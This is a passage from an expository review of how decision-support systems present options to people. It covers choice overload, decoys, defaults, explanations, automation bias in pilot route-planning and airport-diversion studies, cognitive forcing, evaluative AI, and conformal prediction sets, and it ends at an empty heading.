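*Choice overload* is the idea that a long list of options makes people choose worse, put off choosing or regret what they chose. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments on it and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and concluded that overload does occur under certain conditions. It is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

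These conclusions are compatible, because an average near zero can combine harm in some settings with benefit in others. They also explain why no single number of options is right for every adviser. A driver comparing three routes by travel time meets almost none of the four conditions. A commander considering ten placements for her platoons as a battle approaches meets at least the first two. The physicians in Altinger and colleagues' trial could cope with four drugs partly because the drugs were so similar that a wrong choice would have mattered little.

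### Decoys and middle options

The quality of an added option matters, as well as the number of options. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto gave students choices between products that traded one feature against another, such as a cheaper beer and a better one. They then added a *decoy* that was dominated by one of the original products, meaning it was worse on at least one feature and better on none, but was not dominated by the other. Few students chose the decoy, but the product that dominated it became more popular. This contradicted an assumption of most theories of choice, that adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose an existing one.

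A route planner can produce decoys by accident. Brill's method, with a slack of 15 per cent, listed A, D and one of A's near-copies, which could be B:

| Route | Minutes if open | Chance of closure | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | None |
| D | 115 | 2% | None |
| B (slack of 15%) | 102 | 10% | A only |
| E (slack of 25%) | 125 | 3% | D only |

B is a decoy for A, and E is a decoy for D. If decoys influence this driver, raising the slack from 15 to 25 per cent pushes her from A toward D, although A and D have not changed.

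Decoys, which are options added to make a similar but better option more attractive, may not change what a person chooses. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that decoys worked when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually failed when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to produce the effect in most of their attempts that year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that one option dominates another and don't already have a strong preference. Decoys therefore seem fairly unimportant in ordinary shopping. They are more of a concern with AI advisers, because many of them show options in a table of numbers.

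In 1989 Itamar Simonson described a related pattern, the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains support when it becomes the middle one. If the planner shows only A and D, D is the cautious extreme, but adding a 150-minute route that never closes makes D the moderate choice. Simonson found this shift in students' choices between consumer products, and it tended to be stronger when they expected to justify their choices to other people. Later studies have mostly reproduced the effect, though usually with hypothetical purchases.

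Taking the middle option can be reasonable. A shopper who knows nothing about cameras may guess that the shop stocks a range around what most people need. With an AI adviser, whether that guess holds depends on how the software built the list. Brill's method looks for options far from the ones it already has, so the middle of its list is no guide to what most drivers want. The habit's link with justification is more worrying in a headquarters or a hospital, where people routinely have to defend their decisions. A staff that wants its commander to choose a particular plan can present it between a reckless plan and a timid one.

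### Options that are already ticked

A *default* is what happens if the person changes nothing. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35 per cent of people choosing an option when they have to tick a box and 65 per cent when the box is already ticked. The results varied a lot, and a few studies found no effect or an opposite effect.

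Ticking recommended orders in advance has less influence on doctors when they can close the whole alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for patients with kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The alert appeared 1,243 times with the recommended orders already ticked: a drug or a change of dose, a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. Doctors overrode it 59.6 per cent of the time and deferred it another 14.6 per cent. They signed about a third of the recommended orders from inside the alert.

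Doctors may have been right to refuse some of these orders. But the result also suggests that a designer can be mistaken about what the default is. Although the boxes were ticked, dismissing the alert left the patient's treatment unchanged, which was probably easier for a busy doctor. A designer can identify the default with the same check that distinguishes an adviser from a veto system, by looking at what happens when the person does nothing.

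On a route planner, the "recommended" label is a weaker relative of the default, since the driver still has to tap something.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Besides describing the options, an adviser can explain why it prefers one. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation.

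The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. As the display included more explanation, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Earlier research had found that such gains required more time and effort.

The rise in performance matters more than the rise in trust, which would be a poor sign by itself given how often the agent was wrong. One plausible reason performance rose is that an explanation lists what the agent took into account, so the operator can notice that the commander's latest instruction is missing. If she saw only two plans marked first and second, she would have to work out for herself what the agent had missed.

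A *confidence score* is a single number showing how likely the adviser thinks it is to be right. The score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of the options scored at 80 per cent turn out to be right. In related work on agents that explain themselves, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise operators' trust any further. This is not necessarily a flaw, because an accurate display of uncertainty should lower trust in some options.

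In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people a model's confidence scores helped them rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but did not improve the accuracy of their joint decisions with the model. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so they can correct it when it is unsure.

A confidence score also applies only to what the model estimates. A planner with no data on closures could correctly give A a 99 per cent chance of being the quickest route on open roads, while D remains the better choice. The driver would probably read "99%" as a rating of the route as a whole. A label such as "99% sure this is fastest if no road closes" takes up more of the screen but shows her that the score doesn't account for closures.

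### Rejecting advice because a machine gave it

People might also turn down a good option because of where it came from. Air traffic controllers have rejected several tools that suggest how to keep aircraft apart. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested whether 16 professional controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working.

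In the experiment described in Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017), air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, first handled simulated traffic by hand. The same conflict between two aircraft came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points so that nobody would recognise it. In a later session, the controllers received suggestions from what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the suggestions were recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but safe solutions.

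Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, and responded to them faster. In 25 per cent of cases, however, they rejected them.

The experiment couldn't establish whether this apparent prejudice against machines was real, because every suggestion had the same machine label. Westin, Borst and Hilburn varied the label in a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 suggestions, so acceptance varied too little to show whether the label affected it. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so the high acceptance rate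 overstates how much they agreed with the suggestions.

The follow-up suggests that the 25 per cent may instead reflect controllers' own inconsistency. They were fairly consistent about broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other. Westin reports from a wider analysis that they were inconsistent about details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A controller who turned an aircraft right in the first session might prefer another solution later, whoever suggested it.

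The follow-up also tested a display that showed more of the space available for manoeuvre. Nine trainees said it made the reasoning behind a suggestion easier to understand, but they accepted suggestions just as often with the plainer display. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance.

These studies provide better evidence that people like advice resembling their own than that they dislike machines. Westin warns that people can come to accept and trust software that imitates their style, regardless of how well it performs. For example, a planner that had learned a driver's habits could make A look like her own idea.

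### Is a neutral display possible?

There is a good case that no way of showing options is neutral. A navigation app that lists routes has to put one of them first. Alphabetical order would favour route A for no reason, and random order would be fair to the routes over thousands of drivers but would still give each driver one particular order. A plain ranking also makes the gaps between routes look equal, even when A is two minutes faster than B and fifteen minutes faster than D. An adviser that reports both survivors and deaths has to mention one of them first, and removing a pre-ticked box makes doing nothing the default.

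The argument that no display is neutral is convincing, but a designer can still have good reasons to prefer one display to another. A useful test is whether she could tell the driver exactly why the screen looks as it does, and whether the driver would still want it that way. Putting a route on top because it is the fastest, as the driver asked, passes this test, but putting it there because it goes past a restaurant that pays the company does not. Showing separate counts of deaths passes easily, since people understand them better than running totals.

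Tannenbaum's prescribing menu is a harder case. A hospital could tell its doctors that the layout is meant to discourage aggressive treatment. Some would welcome it for their patients' sake, and others would feel managed. The hospital might be able to justify the layout to patients, but that would only justify influencing the doctors. It wouldn't show that the doctors still controlled the choice.

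The test also relies on people knowing how a display affects them, which they often won't. Designers can check for an effect by showing different users different versions of the same options. If survival and mortality figures lead to different choices, the adviser can show a person the other version after she has chosen and ask whether she wants to change her mind. A choice that stays the same under both wordings meets Tversky and Kahneman's standard, at least for those two wordings. Asking twice is too slow for routine shopping but reasonable before lung surgery.

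Redelmeier suggested an easier check for doctors, which was to name their second choice and make sure the first is better. This should also help with decoys. A driver who has settled on D would have to compare it directly with A, without E. Deleting E would be risky, because it is still the best route for someone towing a caravan. The planner could instead list E below the other two and note that it is slower than D and slightly more likely to close, but uses a different bridge.

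## How an early suggestion narrows what people consider

With an open option set, a driver can add a route that the planner missed, but only if she thinks of one. The planner's routes are usually on the screen before she starts thinking about alternatives. If they affect which parts of the map she looks at, she may never think of another route.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots. Each pilot used a planning tool to decide what an aircraft should do about bad weather on four simulated flights. The tool displayed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. It had three versions, and ten pilots used each:

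- Sketching only: the pilot clicked on navigation points to draw a route, and the computer worked out its time, fuel and best altitudes.
- Route on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic suggestion: as soon as the case opened, the computer displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could take it, request another or sketch his own.

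### Two flights with a good suggestion

The first flight was from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and a line of thunderstorms lay in the way. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots flew that route. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose it, and six stayed farther from the storms than it did. Four of those ten had also worked out a southern route in detail, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

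The pilots with computer routes therefore considered less, but it did them no harm. Layton and colleagues regard all the popular northern routes as reasonable, and two of the pilots who sketched their own routes wasted fuel by leaving the original path too late.

On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the suggestion clearly helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, but a southern route ran into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which added about eight minutes and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could request a route.

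### A route between two storms

Layton and colleagues designed the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to make the computer fail. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some rose well above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it would send an aircraft through any gap in the forecast storms. It automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. A western route was safer, but some turbulence was forecast along it, so the program offered it only to pilots who relaxed their limits.

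One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, compared with three of the pilots who could request a route and four of those who got the suggestion automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this difference between one pilot and four as one design causing "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these counts. If the version made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the sketchers' favour about 15 per cent of the time.

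Sketching also led to some poor routes here. One sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had a single storm near Dallas and only a few sensible ways past it. The computer suggested going north, which saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Five sketchers, five pilots who could request routes and seven who got the automatic suggestion went north, while ten pilots across the three groups preferred the safer southern side. A difference of two pilots is weak evidence that the automatic suggestion influenced the choice, and Layton and colleagues treat this case mainly as a sign that experienced pilots weigh fuel against risk differently.

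### Trust or attention

One explanation for the San Antonio flight is that the pilots trusted the computer's route too much to check it properly, which is automation bias in its usual sense. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found this bias in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid monitored the flight better.

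Layton and colleagues think labels such as "overreliance" are too shallow to guide a designer. They base their own explanation on what pilots looked at and said as they worked. A pilot who sketched his own route had to build it one leg at a time. On the Northbrook flight, this brought him to a navigation point where he could either turn toward his destination or stay north for another leg. To decide, he looked at a close-up of the map, saw that the shorter leg ran near the edge of the forecast storm, and started to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. A pilot who received a complete route usually looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storm. He could miss the danger even if he trusted the computer no more than the first pilot did.

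The two explanations lead to different predictions. If over-trust is the cause, pilots who get a suggestion should check less and compare fewer routes on every flight. Lowering their trust, perhaps by telling them how often the computer is wrong, should protect them. If attention is the cause, the effect should depend on the map and the weather, because drawing a route helps only when it leads pilots to look at the dangerous part. Pilots could also compare several routes and still miss the danger. The remedy would be to take them through the suggested route leg by leg, however much they trust it.

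Layton and colleagues counted the pilots who worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm:

| Flight to | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbrook | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

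On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion compared routes in different directions, yet four of the ten still accepted the poor one. Blind trust is therefore an unlikely explanation. The count of nine may overstate how hard the pilots searched, since the computer had already given them one complete route and they needed only one more to be counted. Several of them worked out the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, rejected it and went back to the eastern route. They don't seem to have asked what would happen to the eastern route if the storms moved.

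The attention account also explains why the only sketcher to choose the eastern route did so, even though he had no suggestion to trust. At each navigation point he picked the leg that stayed farthest from the nearest storm, and these local choices took his route between the two big storms. Afterwards he said the western route was clearly better.

Attention therefore seems to explain more of the results, but some kind of trust probably contributed. Pilots who reject one route for a single fault but keep the computer's without checking it for faults are trusting the computer to some degree. The experiment can't fully separate the two causes, because no version of the tool made pilots inspect a computer-generated route leg by leg.

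### Relying on a person to catch the failure

Designers who know their software is brittle often rely on the user to notice when it fails. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, examined this safeguard by having 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots use the flight-planning tool. They found that an early suggestion can affect both how a person assesses the situation and how she evaluates the alternatives. This weakens the safeguard, because the person checking the computer's plan has formed her view of the weather while looking at that plan.

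How much this matters depends on how often the software fails. Suppose a suggestion is as good as the one on the Joliet flight 95 times in 100, and as poor as the one on the San Antonio flight the other five times. At the rates in the 1994 experiment, pilots with automatic suggestions would fly between the storms on two flights in 100, and sketchers on one flight in 200. The sketchers would also take the slower route on 38 flights in 100, losing about five hours in total. An airline would probably rather lose the five hours. If the suggestion were poor only once in 10,000 flights, the airline might reasonably prefer automatic suggestions. These rates come from only ten pilots per group, so they are very rough.

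Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's program Weasel lists the ways an enemy force might deploy, given assumptions that a military analyst can switch on or off. One assumption is that the enemy won't leave a delaying unit alone on a line of approach. If the analyst switches it on and the enemy does leave a unit alone there, none of the listed deployments will match what happens. In their paper *Weasel*, they argue that no designer can remove such brittleness entirely, because every model simplifies the world. But they built the program partly because expert analysts made a similar mistake without it. Some fixated on an assumption, often one they had never stated, and forgot to question it when circumstances changed.

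### Pilots and a closed airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked a similar question about diversions, in which pilots have to choose another airport to land at. They put 32 professional pilots, one at a time, in front of a flight simulator and a tablet that listed nearby airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the software:

- Plain table: the runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each airport.
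- Recommendations: the same table in order of a computed score, with up to three airports marked as recommended.
- Hints: coloured warnings beside possible problems, available during normal flight as well as in an emergency, but no recommendations.
- Hints and recommendations: hints during normal flight, then recommendations when something went wrong.

In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilot was due to land there. The software's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But its score left out traffic, and other aircraft bound for Hamburg would go to Hanover too. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table.

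| Version | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hints | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No one who chose Hanover had considered the traffic. Only the increase from one pilot to six is statistically significant. The smaller increases in the other two groups and the gap between six and three could be due to chance.

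The figures for Berlin show how a short list can narrow a choice. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, but none of the eight with recommendations alone did. The software didn't recommend it, because its weather was slightly worse. Berlin was still in the table those pilots saw, and any pilot who asked learned that the airline would accept it. In 1994 Layton and colleagues suggested that showing the best route of each kind might keep pilots involved, but warned that pilots might fixate on whatever the computer listed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that exact design, since their software only marked the highest scores, but their result fits the warning well.

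The pilots with hints had no recommendation to trust, yet four of them also overlooked the traffic. The software had marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Many pilots judged the runways usable but still found the red hard to ignore. This again suggests that software can mislead people by directing their attention, though the evidence is limited because only eight pilots used each version.

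In the group given only recommendations, three pilots set them aside and came up with their own options. Two of those three were the only pilots in the group who thought of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues describe the three pilots' approach as reasoning forward from the situation to a decision, instead of backward from a recommended answer. They had hoped that hints during normal flight would encourage forward reasoning by helping pilots prepare a plan before anything went wrong.

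This preparation worked best in another scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Many pilots with hints had already picked an airport for an urgent landing, so those who then got a recommendation could treat it as confirmation. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who got only recommendations, although the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The preparation helped less when an engine failure first kept pilots busy for several minutes, or when Hamburg airport closed and they needed a convenient airport instead of a close one.

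Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone in any scenario, apparently because they had to spend time checking the recommendations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that pilots seemed to prefer unobtrusive help to a ranked list at the moment of decision. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of work. It allows recommendations if they are easy to verify, or if the software has supported the person's own reasoning leading up to them.

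Newer software might avoid the Hanover mistake in a different way. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language model, connected to a flight simulator, that could recommend an airport suited to a particular system failure and the current weather. A language model isn't limited to the columns of a table, so it might also take traffic into account. It would still miss other things, and pilots might find its omissions harder to predict than a table's, because they can read the table's columns.

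### Making the person go first

If early suggestions narrow what people consider, one remedy is to hold them back. *Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can rely on a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One design required people to give their own answer before seeing the computer's, another made them wait for the computer's answer, and the third showed it only if they clicked.

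People still followed some wrong advice with these designs, but less often than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the designs may be least helpful to the people who most need them.

The 1994 results are a reason to be careful about relying on a system that gives advice only on request. On the Northbrook flight, pilots who had to ask for a route took the computer's suggestion exactly as often as those who got it automatically. Asking takes one click, so a person can do it before thinking about the problem. That thinking is much harder to skip if she has to sketch a route first.

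Zhang and colleagues also object that cognitive forcing leaves people without help while they work out their own answer. A pilot in an emergency may not have several minutes to do that. Sometimes the task itself delays the recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, a recorded voice described each patient while the facts appeared on a display. Any recommendation about a blood transfusion or brain surgery came only after the last fact, so it didn't compete with the description.

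One pilot in the 2024 study compared this remedy to good practice between colleagues. A captain who announces her preferred airport will probably get agreement from her first officer, so she should ask for his opinion before she gives hers. This works because the first officer can form his opinion while she forms hers. Software can likewise calculate its answer at once and hide it until the pilot has named an airport.

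### Commenting on the person's own plan

An adviser can also comment on a person's plan instead of offering its own. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. In the study, 21 participants managed an imaginary investor's portfolio by choosing among 31 funds. In one round, a language model recommended funds. In another, participants wrote down a plan and their reasons for it, and the model inserted comments into that text. The order of the rounds varied between participants.

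| | Recommendations | Comments on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined (average) | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred this version | 11 people | 10 people |

Participants looked at about 50% more funds when they had to write a plan, which is the wider search that the remedy is meant to produce. They also took twice as long, mostly because of the writing. Reicherts and colleagues report slightly better outcomes with comments, but the evidence is weak. Portfolios spread to an average of 3.0 more countries after comments and 2.3 more after recommendations, but results varied between participants by far more than this difference. The balance across industries improved slightly more with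 recommendations. They ran no significance tests because they meant the study to be exploratory.

Comments can also narrow a person's thinking. In the interviews, several participants treated them as confirmation, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Another wanted the assistant to be less tied to the participant's own approach. A comment on a driver's plan to cross one bridge, for example, may improve that plan without mentioning another bridge. An adviser could reduce this problem by commenting first and then showing one route that differs as much as possible from the driver's, though the driver would have more to read before setting off.

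Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted software to comment earlier. They would themselves list the criteria for choosing an airport, and the software would suggest any they had forgotten. This seems promising, since people leave out many of their objectives when they list them unaided. It wouldn't have helped with Hanover unless the software could suggest traffic as a criterion.

### Evidence for and against each option

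In 2023 Tim Miller proposed that decision-support systems should stop recommending answers. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the software gives evidence for and against each hypothesis, and the person judges between them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes how this could work for a doctor examining a patch of skin. The software rules out unlikely conditions and lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and another skin cancer, without recommending any of them. For each one, it shows the image features that support the diagnosis and those that count against it.

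*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tests a version that calculates the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, this is usually

$$\text{WoE} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose a feature appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of other patches. It is three times as likely to appear if the patch is a melanoma, so its weight is log 3, which is positive and counts in favour of melanoma. A feature that is rarer in melanomas than in other patches has a negative weight and counts against melanoma.

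In two experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation and an explanation, and they relied less on wrong advice. They also rejected the machine's help slightly more often when it would have been useful. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement from Miller's approach. Its participants made little use of the evidence, perhaps partly because they saw it only if they asked for it. People who would accept a recommendation without checking it may not bother to open two lists of evidence either.

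Even in the successful experiments, participants who received evidence for and against each hypothesis concentrated on that evidence more than on their own background knowledge. This helps if the evidence is complete, but people may overlook whatever it omits. For the Hamburg diversion, the software could have listed Hanover's good weather and ample remaining fuel, along with any minor drawbacks in its table, and a pilot might have weighed all of this carefully without thinking about traffic.

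A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study suggested adding an empty column to the table, where pilots could enter anything the software doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The column would be very easy to add and would remind pilots that the table leaves things out, though they would still have to work out what to write in it.

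## Systems that let the person choose only from the list

Letting people choose options outside the machine's list protects them from its omissions only if they can tell when to do so. Most of the pilots who saw recommendations on the flight to Hamburg couldn't, and cognitive forcing only partly helps. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany avoid the problem by requiring people to choose from the list, so they don't have to judge when to trust it. But people will then always be wrong when the right answer isn't on the list, so the designer needs to control how often that happens.

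### Lists that contain the right answer nine times in ten

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives the designer this control. It applies to classification, where each case has one right label, such as the animal in a photograph. The designer needs a trained classifier, which gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1, and a *calibration set* of cases with known answers. The method has three steps:

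1. For each calibration case, subtract the classifier's score for the right label from 1. A high result means the right answer looked unlikely to the classifier.
2. Choose $\alpha$, the share of lists that may lack the right answer. Sort the $m$ results from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the cutoff $\hat q$.
3. For a new case $x$, list every label $y$ whose score $f_y(x)$ is high enough:

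$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - f_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th result. If the cutoff is 0.85, the list includes every label that scores at least 0.15. A blurry photograph that scores 0.50 for dog, 0.28 for cat and 0.17 for bear gets a list with all three labels.

The method works even with a poor classifier, but the lists are longer. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among theirs, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th.

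That 90 per cent is an average over many calibration sets, and the figure for one small set can be much lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the usual guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from those in the calibration set, which is when software tends to be unreliable.

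A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer but harder to choose from. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models this with two imaginary users. One is an expert who always recognises the right label if it is on the list, and the other picks a label at random. With made-up figures for two lists, they would do as follows:

| List | Contains the right label | Expert is right | Guesser is right |
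|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 labels | 95% | 95% | 19% |

The expert should get the long list, and the guesser should get the short one. Real people fall in between, so the designer has to find the best $\alpha$ by testing different values on them.

### Binding lists against open ones

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran such a test with 2,751 people recruited online. The participants made 194,407 predictions about which of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an oven, appeared in a distorted photograph. On their own, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time, while the classifier's top choice was right 84.8 per cent of the time.

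In the binding version, participants could choose only from the list. The open version added "Other", which let them pick any label that the list left out. Participants were more accurate with binding lists at every competitive value of $\alpha$. At very high values, accuracy in the two versions converged because the method often produced an empty list, in which case both versions let people choose any label.

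The result is surprising, since the open version lets people give the right answer even when the list omits it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that, in the open version, participants found the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. But those wrong answers include labels picked from the list, a mistake people could also have made if they had been restricted to it. A better comparison would include only people who answered from outside the list, and count how many gained by doing so and how many lost.

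The classifier's lead of almost nine points probably matters too, because leaving the list meant disagreeing with something that was usually better at the task. The participants were not specialists, and a radiologist who outperformed her software might lose more from a binding list than she gained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites several experiments in which such lists helped people, but notes that practical use still lags behind the methods.

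To find the best $\alpha$ quickly, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a person who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. One answer then gives information about many values of $\alpha$. The same assumption also matters for measuring harm.

### From labels to actions

When decisions come in sequence, each choice changes the next one, and there is usually no answer key to calibrate on. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, therefore start from an AI agent that scores every available action. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the person may take the best-scoring action or any other action $a$ that satisfies

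$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge \tilde q_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the rescaled score, $W$ is a small random boost and $\varepsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. For five actions with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, and no boost, the rule works like this:

| $\varepsilon$ | Lowest score allowed | Actions the person may choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3 |
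| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

When the setting is 0, the AI in effect makes the decision, and when it is 1, the person gets no help from the AI. The setting resembles the slack in Brill's method, but the rule doesn't include a search for varied options, so those on the list may be nearly identical.

The random boost makes it easier to search for a good $\varepsilon$. Without it, the third action is off the list at 0.089 and on it at 0.091, so a tiny change in $\varepsilon$ could suddenly change how well people perform. Every action except the best gets the boost, which is usually about 0.01 or less. With the boost, the third action appears about 5 per cent of the time at 0.07, 32 per cent at 0.08 and always from 0.09 upward. Because the mix of lists changes gradually, average performance does too.

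Straitouri and colleagues use this smoothness in a *bandit* algorithm, a method that learns which of several options pays best by trying them. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play a number of games at the midpoint of each half and average their results.
3. Drop any interval whose midpoint did so much worse than the best one that, given how slowly performance changes, no setting inside it could be the best.
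4. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint, until the budget of games runs out.

Step 3 would be unsafe if performance could change abruptly between nearby settings, because an excellent setting might then be right beside a bad one. Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how steeply performance can change, but they gave the algorithm a much stricter limit in their test, so the proof doesn't guarantee that step 3 was safe there. In replays of recorded games, the algorithm still found the best setting, and it did better than a search spread evenly over the range did with the same number of games.

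### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested the rule on a game that 1,600 people each played ten times. The map is a grid of 100 forest tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile. Any other burning tile goes out by itself after three turns, but may spread the fire first. A healthy tile with three trees has a 30 per cent chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so with two burning neighbours its chance is 51 per cent.

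The AI had learned from 150,000 simulated games. When the rule excluded a burning tile, the tile appeared faded and the player could not select it. Each player played with several values of $\varepsilon$, with about 400 games at each value.

At the best $\varepsilon$, close to 0.1, the average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than when people played alone and 2.31 per cent higher than when the AI played alone. People played alone when $\varepsilon$ was 1, which let them put out any burning tile. On these figures the pair achieved complementarity, even though the AI was much better at the game than the people.

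These percentages need some care, because every reward in the game is negative. The reward for a turn is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a "29.65 per cent higher" reward means that about 30 per cent fewer tiles burned. (The measure also counts later losses slightly less than early ones.) Suppose people alone lost 40 tiles per game. The reported percentages would then give:

| | Tiles lost | Tiles saved |
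|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AI alone | 28.8 | 71.2 |
| People with the binding list | 28.1 | 71.9 |

Measured by tiles saved, the same results would be gains of 20 per cent over people and 0.9 per cent over the AI. On a map of 100 tiles, 2.31 per cent of the losses can't be much more than two tiles, whatever the real averages were.

### Was the best setting just lucky?

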